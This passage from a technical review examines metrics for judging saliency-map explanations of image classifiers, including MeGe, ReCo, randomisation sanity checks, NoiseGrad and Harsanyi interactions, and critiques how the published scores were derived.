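Whatever the reason, the omission makes the published result look more regular than the full set of experiments. It also removes the kind of damage closest to ordinary poor generalisation. A network trained on too few examples still learns from correct labels and has intact weights, like many networks in practice. Few of those have 30% wrong labels, and fewer still have random noise in their weights. If MeGe responds strongly to the artificial damage but weakly to a shortage of data, it will be less useful for spotting networks that generalise badly for everyday reasons.

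### Fidelity stayed the same

Fel and colleagues also checked whether damage affects fidelity. They blacked out 15% of an image at a time and averaged the scores over 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, neither wrong labels nor weight noise had much effect.

They had expected this and use it to argue that fidelity alone isn't enough. They think fidelity should come first, because it limits how much the other two scores can be trusted. If a heat map doesn't describe the network, its stability isn't evidence about the network either.

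The steady fidelity also suggests, at least on ImageNet, that MeGe fell because the networks' own computations had become less alike. If the damage had instead made the explanation methods work less well, leaving unstable maps that no longer described anything, fidelity would probably have fallen too. This argument depends on a reliable fidelity measure, though, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found such measures to be highly variable and sensitive to the value that replaces the hidden pixels.

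On CIFAR-10, fidelity varied widely between methods, even for undamaged networks. The table includes Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the network's internal maps differently.

| Method | Fidelity | MeGe |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 |
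| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.55 |

By Fel and colleagues' standard, only the first three methods reveal much about these networks. Integrated gradients has almost the lowest fidelity, yet its MeGe is slightly higher than that of RISE. This weakens the evidence from several of the degradation runs. Changes in the MeGe of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with the features the network relies on. The same may be true on EuroSAT, but Fel and colleagues give no fidelity scores for that data set.

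### How much of MeGe comes from the picture

Fel and colleagues' results show how much multiplying a method's scores by the picture can raise its MeGe. They define the saliency map as the size of the gradient, and gradient times input as that map multiplied by the picture. Any difference in MeGe between the two methods must therefore come from the multiplication.

| Data set | Accuracy | Saliency MeGe | Gradient times input MeGe |
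|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 95% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 88% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

On Fashion-MNIST, multiplying the gradient by the input tripled the score. The clothes in that data set appear on a black background, and black pixels have a value of zero, so gradient times input assigns them a value of zero for every network. Two networks' maps therefore agree on the whole background, whatever the networks have learned. Degrading a network can't change this agreement, so the background tends to make the method look more robust than it is.

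ReCo should be harder to inflate, because it rewards differences between explanations as well as similarities. Yet on Fashion-MNIST it rose from 0.10 for saliency to 0.37 for gradient times input. The shapes of the clothes may be responsible. Shirts, pullovers and coats are easy to confuse with one another, and they fill most of the frame. Trousers and sandals are easier to recognise and leave more of it black. The pictures on which networks disagree would then also have the least background, which alone would increase the distances between the networks' maps. Fel and colleagues don't test this, but leaving the background pixels out of the comparison would be a simple check.

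The table also shows that MeGe doesn't rise and fall with accuracy across data sets. The MeGe score for saliency is highest on CIFAR-10, where the networks were least accurate. Because the data sets differ in many other ways, this is only weak evidence about whether MeGe tracks generalisation within a single data set, but it does show that a score such as 0.45 doesn't mean the same thing on every data set.

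### Equal accuracy, different scores: 1-Lipschitz networks

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues compared the ResNet-18s with 1-Lipschitz networks. A 1-Lipschitz network can't change its output by more than the change in its input:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ |x₁ − x₂| for any two inputs x₁ and x₂.

This limits the size of the gradient everywhere, which rules out steep ripples such as 0.01 × sin(1000x). Fel and colleagues chose these networks because earlier work had found them robust and had linked the limit on their slopes to better generalisation. Both types of network were about 78% accurate, give or take 4 points, but their ReCo scores were very different.

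| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

ReCo is the sum of two success rates minus 1, so a score of 0.90 means that the two rates average 95%. One could almost always tell from the distance between two networks' SmoothGrad maps whether the networks agreed. For the ResNets, the average was 57.5%, not much better than the 50% from guessing. MeGe was also higher for the 1-Lipschitz networks than for the ResNets with every method except Grad-CAM++.

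Fel and colleagues conclude that some networks are easier to explain than others, and that researchers should look for better networks as well as better explanation methods. That seems right, but it makes ReCo harder to use as a sign of generalisation. If two types of network do equally well on new data and one scores six times as high as the other, the score must depend heavily on something besides generalisation. So a low ReCo for a ResNet isn't evidence that it generalises worse than a 1-Lipschitz network.

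The network's smoothness is the obvious candidate explanation for the gains. The four methods that use the gradient with respect to the pixels gained between 0.41 and 0.75, while Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only with respect to the last convolutional layer, gained 0.03. Smoother pixel gradients can't explain all the gains, because RISE uses no gradients and still gained 0.32. But a 1-Lipschitz network also responds less abruptly when RISE hides parts of the picture, so smoothness could be helping RISE as well.

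A defender of ReCo could reply that the score tracks memorisation rather than accuracy. Two networks can have the same test accuracy but different training accuracy, and the one with the smaller generalisation gap has presumably memorised less. A limit on the slope makes it harder to fit arbitrary labels, so the 1-Lipschitz networks may well have had the smaller gap. If so, their higher scores would be what the theory predicts. Fel and colleagues don't report the training accuracy needed to check whether the gaps differed.

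The comparison also changes several things at once. The 1-Lipschitz networks had only three convolutional layers, and they used a different activation function and a different kind of pooling. A network with the same layers but no Lipschitz constraint might also have scored higher than a ResNet-18, and training one would have shown how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

Fel's later doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), treats the scores mainly as a way to compare networks and find those with the best explanations. It also reports that, in tests with real users, attribution maps were good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but did little to help people understand the models in complex ones. Fel suggests that the models may not reason enough like people, or that the maps may reveal too little because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not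 what it detects there. A high MeGe or ReCo would not fix the second problem, because a map can be stable, consistent and faithful and still leave its reader unsure what the network has detected in the highlighted area.

### Scores that the formula cannot produce

Under the printed definitions, MeGe is 1 / (1 + mean distance) and the distance can't exceed 1, so the minimum score is 0.5. Many of the scores in both versions of the paper are lower than that. The saliency score of 0.449 on CIFAR-10 would require a mean distance of 1.23, and one Grad-CAM score of 0.039 on CIFAR-100 would require a mean distance of 24.6.

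Keeping the sign of the correlation would allow distances of up to 2 and scores as low as 0.33, so it could not explain the score of 0.039. It would make the saliency score possible, but only if the maps of different networks tended to rank the pixels in opposite orders, which is implausible.

The comparison with random heat maps also shows that the published scores can't have come from the printed formula and distance. Two unrelated maps have a rank correlation close to 0, so their distance is close to 1 and the formula gives a MeGe of about 0.5. On ImageNet, saliency scored 0.40 and SmoothGrad 0.36, which would make both worse than random. But Fel and colleagues report that every method beat the random maps, so the random maps must have scored below 0.36.

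The scores may be one minus the mean distance, which is the average absolute rank correlation. Random maps would then score close to 0, and every printed value would be possible. Alternatively, some scores may come from a different distance. Fel and colleagues tried six, including two that can exceed 1 (the sum of the absolute differences between two maps, and the square root of the sum of their squared differences). They tested the six by moving a bright spot across a blank picture in 100 steps, and by adding increasing noise to a picture. All six distances grew with the size of the change. Fel and colleagues chose rank correlation largely because earlier researchers had used it.

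The choice of formula affects how serious the damage looks. With 30% wrong labels, Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.723 to 0.531. If the printed formula is right, the average correlation between two networks' maps fell from 0.62 to 0.12, so almost all of the agreement disappeared. If the score is the correlation itself, it fell from 0.72 to 0.53, and most of the agreement remained. The direction is the same either way, since a larger distance always means a lower score. The comparison would be less reliable if the distance had no upper limit, because the result would depend on the size of the attribution scores as well as on how they rank the pixels. Noise in the weights could change the size of the attribution scores without changing the ranking.

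DEEL, the research project that produced the paper, also produced a software library called Xplique. DEEL's *API*, the library's current guide to its metrics, lists MeGe but doesn't give its formula or distance. DEEL writes only that documentation "should be added soon", and made the same promise in the guide to version 1.0.1. The current guide does describe a newer metric based on the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

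### The missing test accuracies

Fel and Vigouroux wanted to know whether explanations get worse as networks generalise less well. To answer that, they would need to compare each explanation score with the test accuracy of the networks it came from. In both versions of the paper, they instead compare the scores with the level of damage, and they report test accuracy only for the undamaged networks. This matters more for some kinds of damage than for others.

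The networks trained with label noise probably lost accuracy steadily, as those of Zhang and colleagues did. But the size of the loss is unknown, so nobody can say how much MeGe falls for each point of accuracy lost.

The reduced-data results are much harder to interpret without accuracy figures. A flat MeGe on EuroSAT could mean that the score failed to detect worse generalisation, or that generalisation did not get worse. With the test accuracies, the exceptions would be some of the most informative results in the preprint, because a useful score should follow accuracy whether it falls or stays level.

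Even the lowest level of weight corruption may have destroyed the networks. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, each unit adds up 288 weighted inputs. A common initialisation scheme gives such weights a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the trained weights were still roughly that size, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would be six times as large. The combined effect of independent weights grows with the sum of their variances, which is about 2 for the original 288 weights. Noise on 5% of them would add about 3.6, and noise on 30% would add about 21.6. If 0.5 is the variance and not the standard deviation, the noise would be even stronger.

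This rough estimate suggests that all three levels of weight noise could have left networks close to guessing. If so, we could learn very little from them about gradual changes in generalisation, and few comparisons would be left to average. With five folds, the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 give 240,000 comparisons between networks. If undamaged networks fit their training pictures perfectly and get 78% of the others right, both networks are right in about 187,000 of these comparisons, which therefore count towards MeGe. Two networks that guess independently among ten classes are both right only 1% of the time, which leaves about 2,400.

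Both scores also rely on the five networks in a condition being about equally accurate. Fel and colleagues confirm this for the undamaged networks, but random noise may have ruined some networks but not others. A working network and a ruined one would often disagree and have very different maps. This would raise ReCo even though neither network had become easier to explain.

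## Comparing explanations before and after damage

MeGe and ReCo compare networks that have the same level of damage. Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler design for their 2018 randomisation tests. They explained an intact network's prediction, explained a randomised network's prediction for the same input, and measured how similar the two maps were. If the maps match, they can't depend much on what the intact network learned. Two methods failed this test badly. Later researchers mostly accepted the reasoning but found that the size of the change is a poor guide to an explanation's quality, partly because pure-noise maps change more than almost any others.

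### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced the weights nearest the output with random values, made a new heat map and compared it with the original. Then they randomised the next block of layers as well, and continued towards the input until, after 17 steps, no learned weights were left. They call this cascading randomisation. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact, to find out which layers a map depends on. They also tested smaller networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

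Besides rank correlation, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. To learn what counts as a low score, they compared real heat maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. The rank correlations and SSIM scores were all within 0.001 of zero, so a score clearly above zero means the maps have something in common.

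Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the weights were lost, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, on any network or data set. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the sharp Guided Backprop map. In the most striking example, an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, Guided Backprop gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with entirely random weights.

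A random network can produce a sensible-looking map because its architecture already responds to the structure of a picture. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby results are above zero. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, as does the gradient, so the object's edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

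### Why integrated gradients looked intact

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. SSIM and the rank correlation of the unsigned scores also remained high. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

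Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value, and randomising the network changes only the slope. Here is an invented example with four pixels:

| Pixel value | Slope, intact | Score, intact | Slope, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.12 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Without the signs, both sets of scores rank the pixels in the same order, from darkest to brightest, so the correlation is 1. With the signs, the correlation is only 0.2, and over the thousands of pixels in a real picture it would be near zero. Adebayo and colleagues tested this mechanism by multiplying pictures by random numbers instead of gradients. The picture dominated the result, especially when much of it was black.

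Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected that the signs of the scores are part of the explanation and that the method passes the test when they are kept. Adebayo and colleagues had reported results with and without the signs, so the dispute is over which should count. That depends on how the explanation is used. A program that reads the signed scores would detect the damage at once, while someone looking at a single-colour heat map could easily miss it.

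### Training on permuted labels

For their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network of the same architecture trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures for both. The test is an extreme case of label noise, and they ran it on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

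Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backprop maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. With integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorised its labels.

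The label test examines generalisation more directly than the weight test, because the network still works on its training set. But its results are harder to interpret. Retraining a network changes its maps even if the labels are correct. For example, the maps of the two healthy ResNet-50s that Ye and Farnia trained on separate data mostly highlighted different pixels. A large change after shuffling the labels therefore means little unless we know how much retraining alone changes the maps. The comparison also used only test pictures, on which the memorising network was guessing. Its training pictures would have been better for detecting memorisation.

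### A change is not a decline

Both tests show whether an explanation changes, not whether it gets worse. A method that ignored the network and filled its maps with random numbers would get the best possible score, because every map would differ from the last. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also notes that a different map after randomisation doesn't guarantee that the original was correct. The review recommends several randomisation runs, since two maps can be similar by chance.

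Adebayo and colleagues proposed the tests only as a way to rule methods out before use, since a method that produces the same maps for trained and random networks can't help anyone debug a network. Testing whether explanations deteriorate along with generalisation requires a measure of their quality, but similarity to the original map measures only how much they change. Researchers nevertheless began to use the tests to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change is better.

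### Noise and surviving structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued against such rankings. They first showed that another test ranks the methods differently. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution scores and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. A steep fall suggests that the map found what the network relied on. Guided Backprop did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three on the weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, showed the same reversal.

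Part of the reason is that noisy maps score well on the weight test. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If one map is unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average. With both variances at 0.05 and C at 0.001, the factor is then 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01, which looks like an almost complete change. Binder and colleagues proved that no map with a non-negative covariance can do better on average. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps have an advantage that has nothing to do with how well they describe the network.

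The other reason maps can look similar before and after damage is that randomising the top layers changes the network less than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, when they randomised everything above layer 12. The LRP maps still showed the lake as irrelevant, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

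Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues proved this for a single unit that adds up its inputs with random weights. Suppose its inputs form two groups of equal size, and the activations in one are at least ten times as large as those in the other. The chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is about 3%. With 100 times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the chance is 25%. So after the upper layers are randomised, the regions that excite the lower layers will probably still dominate both the output and the map.

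ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the originals. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the network hadn't changed much either. A method could do better on this test only by becoming less faithful, for example by adding noise.

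Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but conclude that the weight test should give only a yes or no answer to whether an explanation responds to randomisation. They suggest refinements, such as ignoring features to which the lower layers don't respond, but these would have to be adapted to each architecture.

Their case against rankings is convincing, but it doesn't restore trust in Guided Backprop. The argument about lower layers applies only when those layers are intact, and in the X-ray example every layer was random. Guided Backprop may also have succeeded on the blurring test partly because blurring destroys edges. A method that highlights the edges of the main object could do well on that test whether or not it reflects the network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such tests depend on how the regions are altered.

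### Tasks on which Guided Backprop passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute matches between the maps of trained and random networks to the choice of task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for a random network may do the same. The two maps then match even if the method describes both networks accurately. ImageNet has a milder version of this problem because its pictures often show one centred object.

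In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it influences both what the trained network learns and which pictures the maps are tested on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose measuring the effect of training on the map for a picture x over several tasks:

effect = Σ P(t | x) × [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)].

The sum runs over tasks t. S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that x came from task t. The original test uses only one ordinary task.

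They designed new tasks that require a network to use a specific part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST digits, chosen at random, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the digit and another to classify the addition, both with 99% test accuracy. For a third task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture in each pair came from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon, and its class was the correct label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

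Guided Backprop passed on all three. For the espresso and baboon pictures, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the test to prefer either method.

Most of their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, the kind of inspection that Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Still, the difference between one highlighted picture and two is easy to see, and it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to training. That doesn't make the method useful on ordinary photographs, where it failed, or able to explain why a network chose one class over another. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for the cat and the dog in the same photo were nearly identical. These findings are compatible if Guided Backprop mainly reflects the lower layers.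 A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out early, whereas a network that recognises both cats and dogs has to keep information about both until the end.

Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if a method needs to respond to the damage on only some tasks, nearly every method will pass, and the test may be too weak to tell them apart. They suggest using artificial tasks whose correct maps are known to help choose a method for each purpose.

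### Repairing the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their Smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture before comparing the intact and randomised networks. This removes much of the noise that had made gradient maps look so responsive. They also randomised the layers from the input upwards, which destroys the strong early signals that Binder and colleagues had found to survive. As expected, the similarity scores of gradient methods rose sharply, while those of Guided Backprop barely changed. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18.

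Their Efficient version doesn't compare maps at all. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

Entropy here measures how evenly the attribution scores spread over a set of bins. If the scores in the original map fall equally into two bins, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If randomisation spreads them equally over four bins, it rises to ln 4, or 1.39, and the result is 1. An edge detector gets 0 because its map stays the same, and pure noise gets about 0 because it was already disordered. The test therefore comes closer to measuring whether an explanation loses information, rather than just whether it changes.

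With this version, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. No method was best on all the networks and data sets. Random maps usually ranked low, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked even lower. Every method responded to randomisation to some degree, so all of them would pass a yes-or-no version of the test.

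Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. A reliable test should give stable results after trivial changes to the inputs or weights and different results after disruptive ones. They gave each version of the test a combined score from 0 to 1 for meeting these requirements, using four sets of explanation methods on each of four combinations of network and data set. The Efficient version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 cases, but the averages were 0.61 for the original, 0.62 for Smooth and 0.65 for Efficient, so the repairs helped only a little.

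Smoothing the maps and scoring their entropy both have drawbacks. Noise may be a real property of a method, so a test that smooths the maps first doesn't help a user who gets unsmoothed ones. The entropy score depends on the number of bins and on factors such as the size of the object in the picture. A more disordered map isn't always worse, because an accurate map of a network that has memorised odd details may be disordered.

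### When noise in the weights improves explanations

Damage to the weights can also be useful. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) makes several noisy copies of a network by multiplying every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution around 1. It then explains the same prediction with each copy and averages the maps. SmoothGrad also averages maps, but adds the noise to the picture instead of the network. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues found that ten copies were enough.

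The noise has to be mild. Bykov and colleagues recommend increasing it until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy beats guessing by 80 points, so its accuracy should fall by 4 points, to 86%. They reason that at this level some of the noisy networks are close to changing their predictions, which makes the features that matter for the decision stand out.

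They tested the method on MNIST digits pasted onto random photographs, so they knew the background was irrelevant to the label. The table gives averages over 256 pictures for a ResNet-9. Localisation measures the extent to which the highest-scoring pixels fall in the area of the digit. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly, so lower sensitivity is better.

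| Method | Localisation | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

NoiseGrad made the maps much more stable and moved them towards the digit. Fidelity was only 0.02 higher than with the plain gradient, while the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The benefit disappeared once the standard deviation of the multipliers passed about 0.4. The networks could then no longer classify the digits, and the maps became noisy again.

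This is consistent with the fall in MeGe that Fel and Vigouroux found after corrupting weights. They compared the maps of separate damaged networks, whereas Bykov and colleagues averaged such maps, which cancels out many of their differences. A single noisy copy could well have a worse map than the original network. Fel and Vigouroux also added much more noise, probably several times as large as the weights. Still, the NoiseGrad results show that accuracy and explanation quality can move in opposite directions when the damage is slight and the explanation is averaged over several noisy copies.

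### Finding faults with explanations

Explanations that respond to damage are useful in practice because they might help people detect a faulty network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced faults into classifiers and checked whether attributions revealed them.

One fault Adebayo and colleagues tested was mislabelled training data. They flipped 10% of the training labels and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It reached 93.2% accuracy on the training set and 88% on the test set, compared with 94% on the test set for a network trained on correct labels. They then compared attribution maps for training pictures between a network trained on the picture with its correct label and one trained on it with the wrong label. The maps looked alike with every method, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. They conclude that attributions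 might be no use for finding mislabelled examples.

That may be too pessimistic. If the training accuracy counts the flipped labels as correct, a network that had learned every true label would need to learn only about a third of the flipped ones to reach 93.2%. When the network still classifies a mislabelled picture of a dog as a dog, a faithful method should produce similar maps. The comparison would be more informative if it covered only pictures whose wrong labels the network had learned.

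High SSIM scores can also be misleading. In another experiment, they computed gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes using two networks, one trained on those pictures and one trained on handwritten digits. The SSIM between the two sets of maps was 0.70, but the rank correlation was 0.001, so the maps looked similar even though their pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

Next they re-initialised the weights of VGG-16 from the output down. As in 2018, Guided Backprop maps hardly changed when the upper layers were re-initialised. The same was true of several other methods that alter the backward calculation and keep mainly positive contributions, including one version of LRP. This agrees with a proof by Sixt and colleagues that such methods produce maps that converge to the same pattern regardless of the upper layers.

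Attributions exposed a network that relied on backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues trained it on images with all the birds in front of the sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then tell empty sky from empty forest with 97% accuracy, and the attribution maps from most methods clearly highlighted the background. This fault is easier to see than mislabelling because the background occupies a particular part of the image.

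### Can people spot a defective network?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 participants. Each acted as a quality tester for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs of four breeds at a time, along with the network's predictions and its attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are some of the median ratings:

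| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but most did so because its predictions were wrong, not because of the maps. They gave the same reason for rejecting a network whose top layer was random and one applied to breeds it had never been trained on. The maps played a large part in participants' decisions only for the network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

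The maps added little when the predictions already revealed the fault, and participants hesitated when the maps were the main clue. It was reasonable for participants to use the predictions, which were visible and easy to check. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, people might rely more on the maps in a field they know nothing about. Hiding the predictions would also test what the maps contribute. The user tests in Fel's 2025 thesis had similarly mixed results.

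### How researchers use the tests now

New explanation methods are now commonly expected to pass the weight test. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) reports both the weight test and the label test, with the same threshold of 95% training accuracy as in 2018. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) includes cascading randomisation and cites the falling correlation as evidence that its method depends on the weights. This is a reasonable use of the test, but a steeper fall does not prove that a method is better.

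Some researchers do use it as a scale. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, scores each method by averaging the correlation over all layers, the practice Binder and colleagues had warned against. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a complete change in the maps as the desirable result. In its cascading test from the top down, the correlations with the original maps were all between −0.24 and 0.28, but when only one layer at a time was randomised, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. By Binder and colleagues' reasoning, the 0.92 needn't be a flaw, because a network with one randomised layer may still work much as before.

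*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation metrics, sorts the proposals from 362 publications into 41 groups. It lists five publications that proposed versions of the weight test, two that proposed versions of the label test, and 119 that proposed tests on data with known correct explanations. These figures count original proposals, not how often each test is used. The survey classifies both randomisation tests under fidelity. It also points out that metrics which require altering the network can help compare explanation methods, but can't show whether a particular explanation is right in actual use. For example, knowing that a method passed tells a doctor little about whether its heat map of a particular scan is right.

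The online edition of the survey, from the German research centre DFKI, lists variants that go beyond heat maps and random weights. In principle, the weight test works for any kind of explanation whose similarity can be measured. One complementary test, proposed by Kindermans and colleagues in 2019, shifts all the inputs by a constant and adjusts the network to cancel the shift, so that the network's internal calculations and outputs stay the same. Unlike in the weight test, a good explanation should not change.

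DFKI justifies the label test by saying that explanations should highlight meaningful structure in the data and not artefacts of memorisation. This confuses the explanation with the network, because a faithful explanation of a network that has memorised its labels should show those artefacts. The label test can therefore measure fidelity only if the researcher has independent evidence of what the network trained on shuffled labels has learned.

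## What networks trained on wrong labels turn out to have learned

Randomisation tests show whether damage changes an explanation, but not what the damaged network has learned instead. A group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied this by splitting a network's output into contributions from groups of input features. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained deep neural networks (DNNs) with up to 30% wrong labels. Networks trained with more wrong labels relied more on combinations of many features. Zhou and colleagues see this as a mark of overfitting, and the group's later experiments are consistent with that. But some of the pattern could come from how they calculate the contributions.

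### Harsanyi interactions

The measure goes back to a 1963 paper on bargaining by John Harsanyi. For a set S of input features, the Harsanyi interaction is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(x_T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of features in S. x_T is the input with every feature outside T masked, usually by replacing it with its average value in the data set. v is a single number that summarises the network's answer. Zhou and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class.

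Suppose a face detector receives a picture with two features, the eyes and the mouth.

| Visible features | Output v | Calculation of I | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| eyes | −1 | −1 − (−2) | 1 |
| mouth | −1.5 | −1.5 − (−2) | 0.5 |
| eyes and mouth | 3 | 3 − (−1) − (−1.5) + (−2) | 3.5 |

The eyes alone raise the output by 1, and the mouth alone raises it by 0.5. Together they raise it by 5, so the extra 3.5 must come from the combination, and masking either one removes this extra amount. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved, so this one has order 2.

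The four interactions add up to 3, the output for the full picture. In general, the output for any masked version of an input equals the sum of the interactions whose features are all visible. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, including a network with random weights, so it can't show that the network uses these groups of features. Zhang's group nevertheless counts it among the guarantees that interactions describe a network faithfully.

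A few interactions account for most of the network's output. Zhou and colleagues found that 80% to 95% of interactions were close to zero. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, also count OR interactions, which take effect when any one of their features is visible. With ten features, there are about 2,000 interactions in total across both kinds. The 100 largest were enough to reproduce the outputs for all the masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997).

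The group has also proved that interactions must be sparse under certain conditions, but damaged networks may not meet them. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) lists as one condition that the network has no interactions above some order, on the grounds that such interactions are overfitted patterns, which networks are unlikely to learn in practice. This assumption is least safe for a network trained on wrong labels. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuned language models, keeps the condition. Zhang, Ren and Lou require instead that the average output rises steadily and smoothly as more features become visible. A network that has memorised a frog photo as "truck" would probably fail this condition too, since seeing more of the photo should make "frog" less likely.

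### Does an interaction recur on test data?

Zhou and colleagues consider an interaction generalisable if it has similar effects on training and test examples of the same class. They average each interaction's effect over the training examples and over the test examples, and list positive and negative effects separately so that no entry is below zero. They then calculate the Jaccard similarity between the training and test lists by pairing matching entries and dividing the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones.

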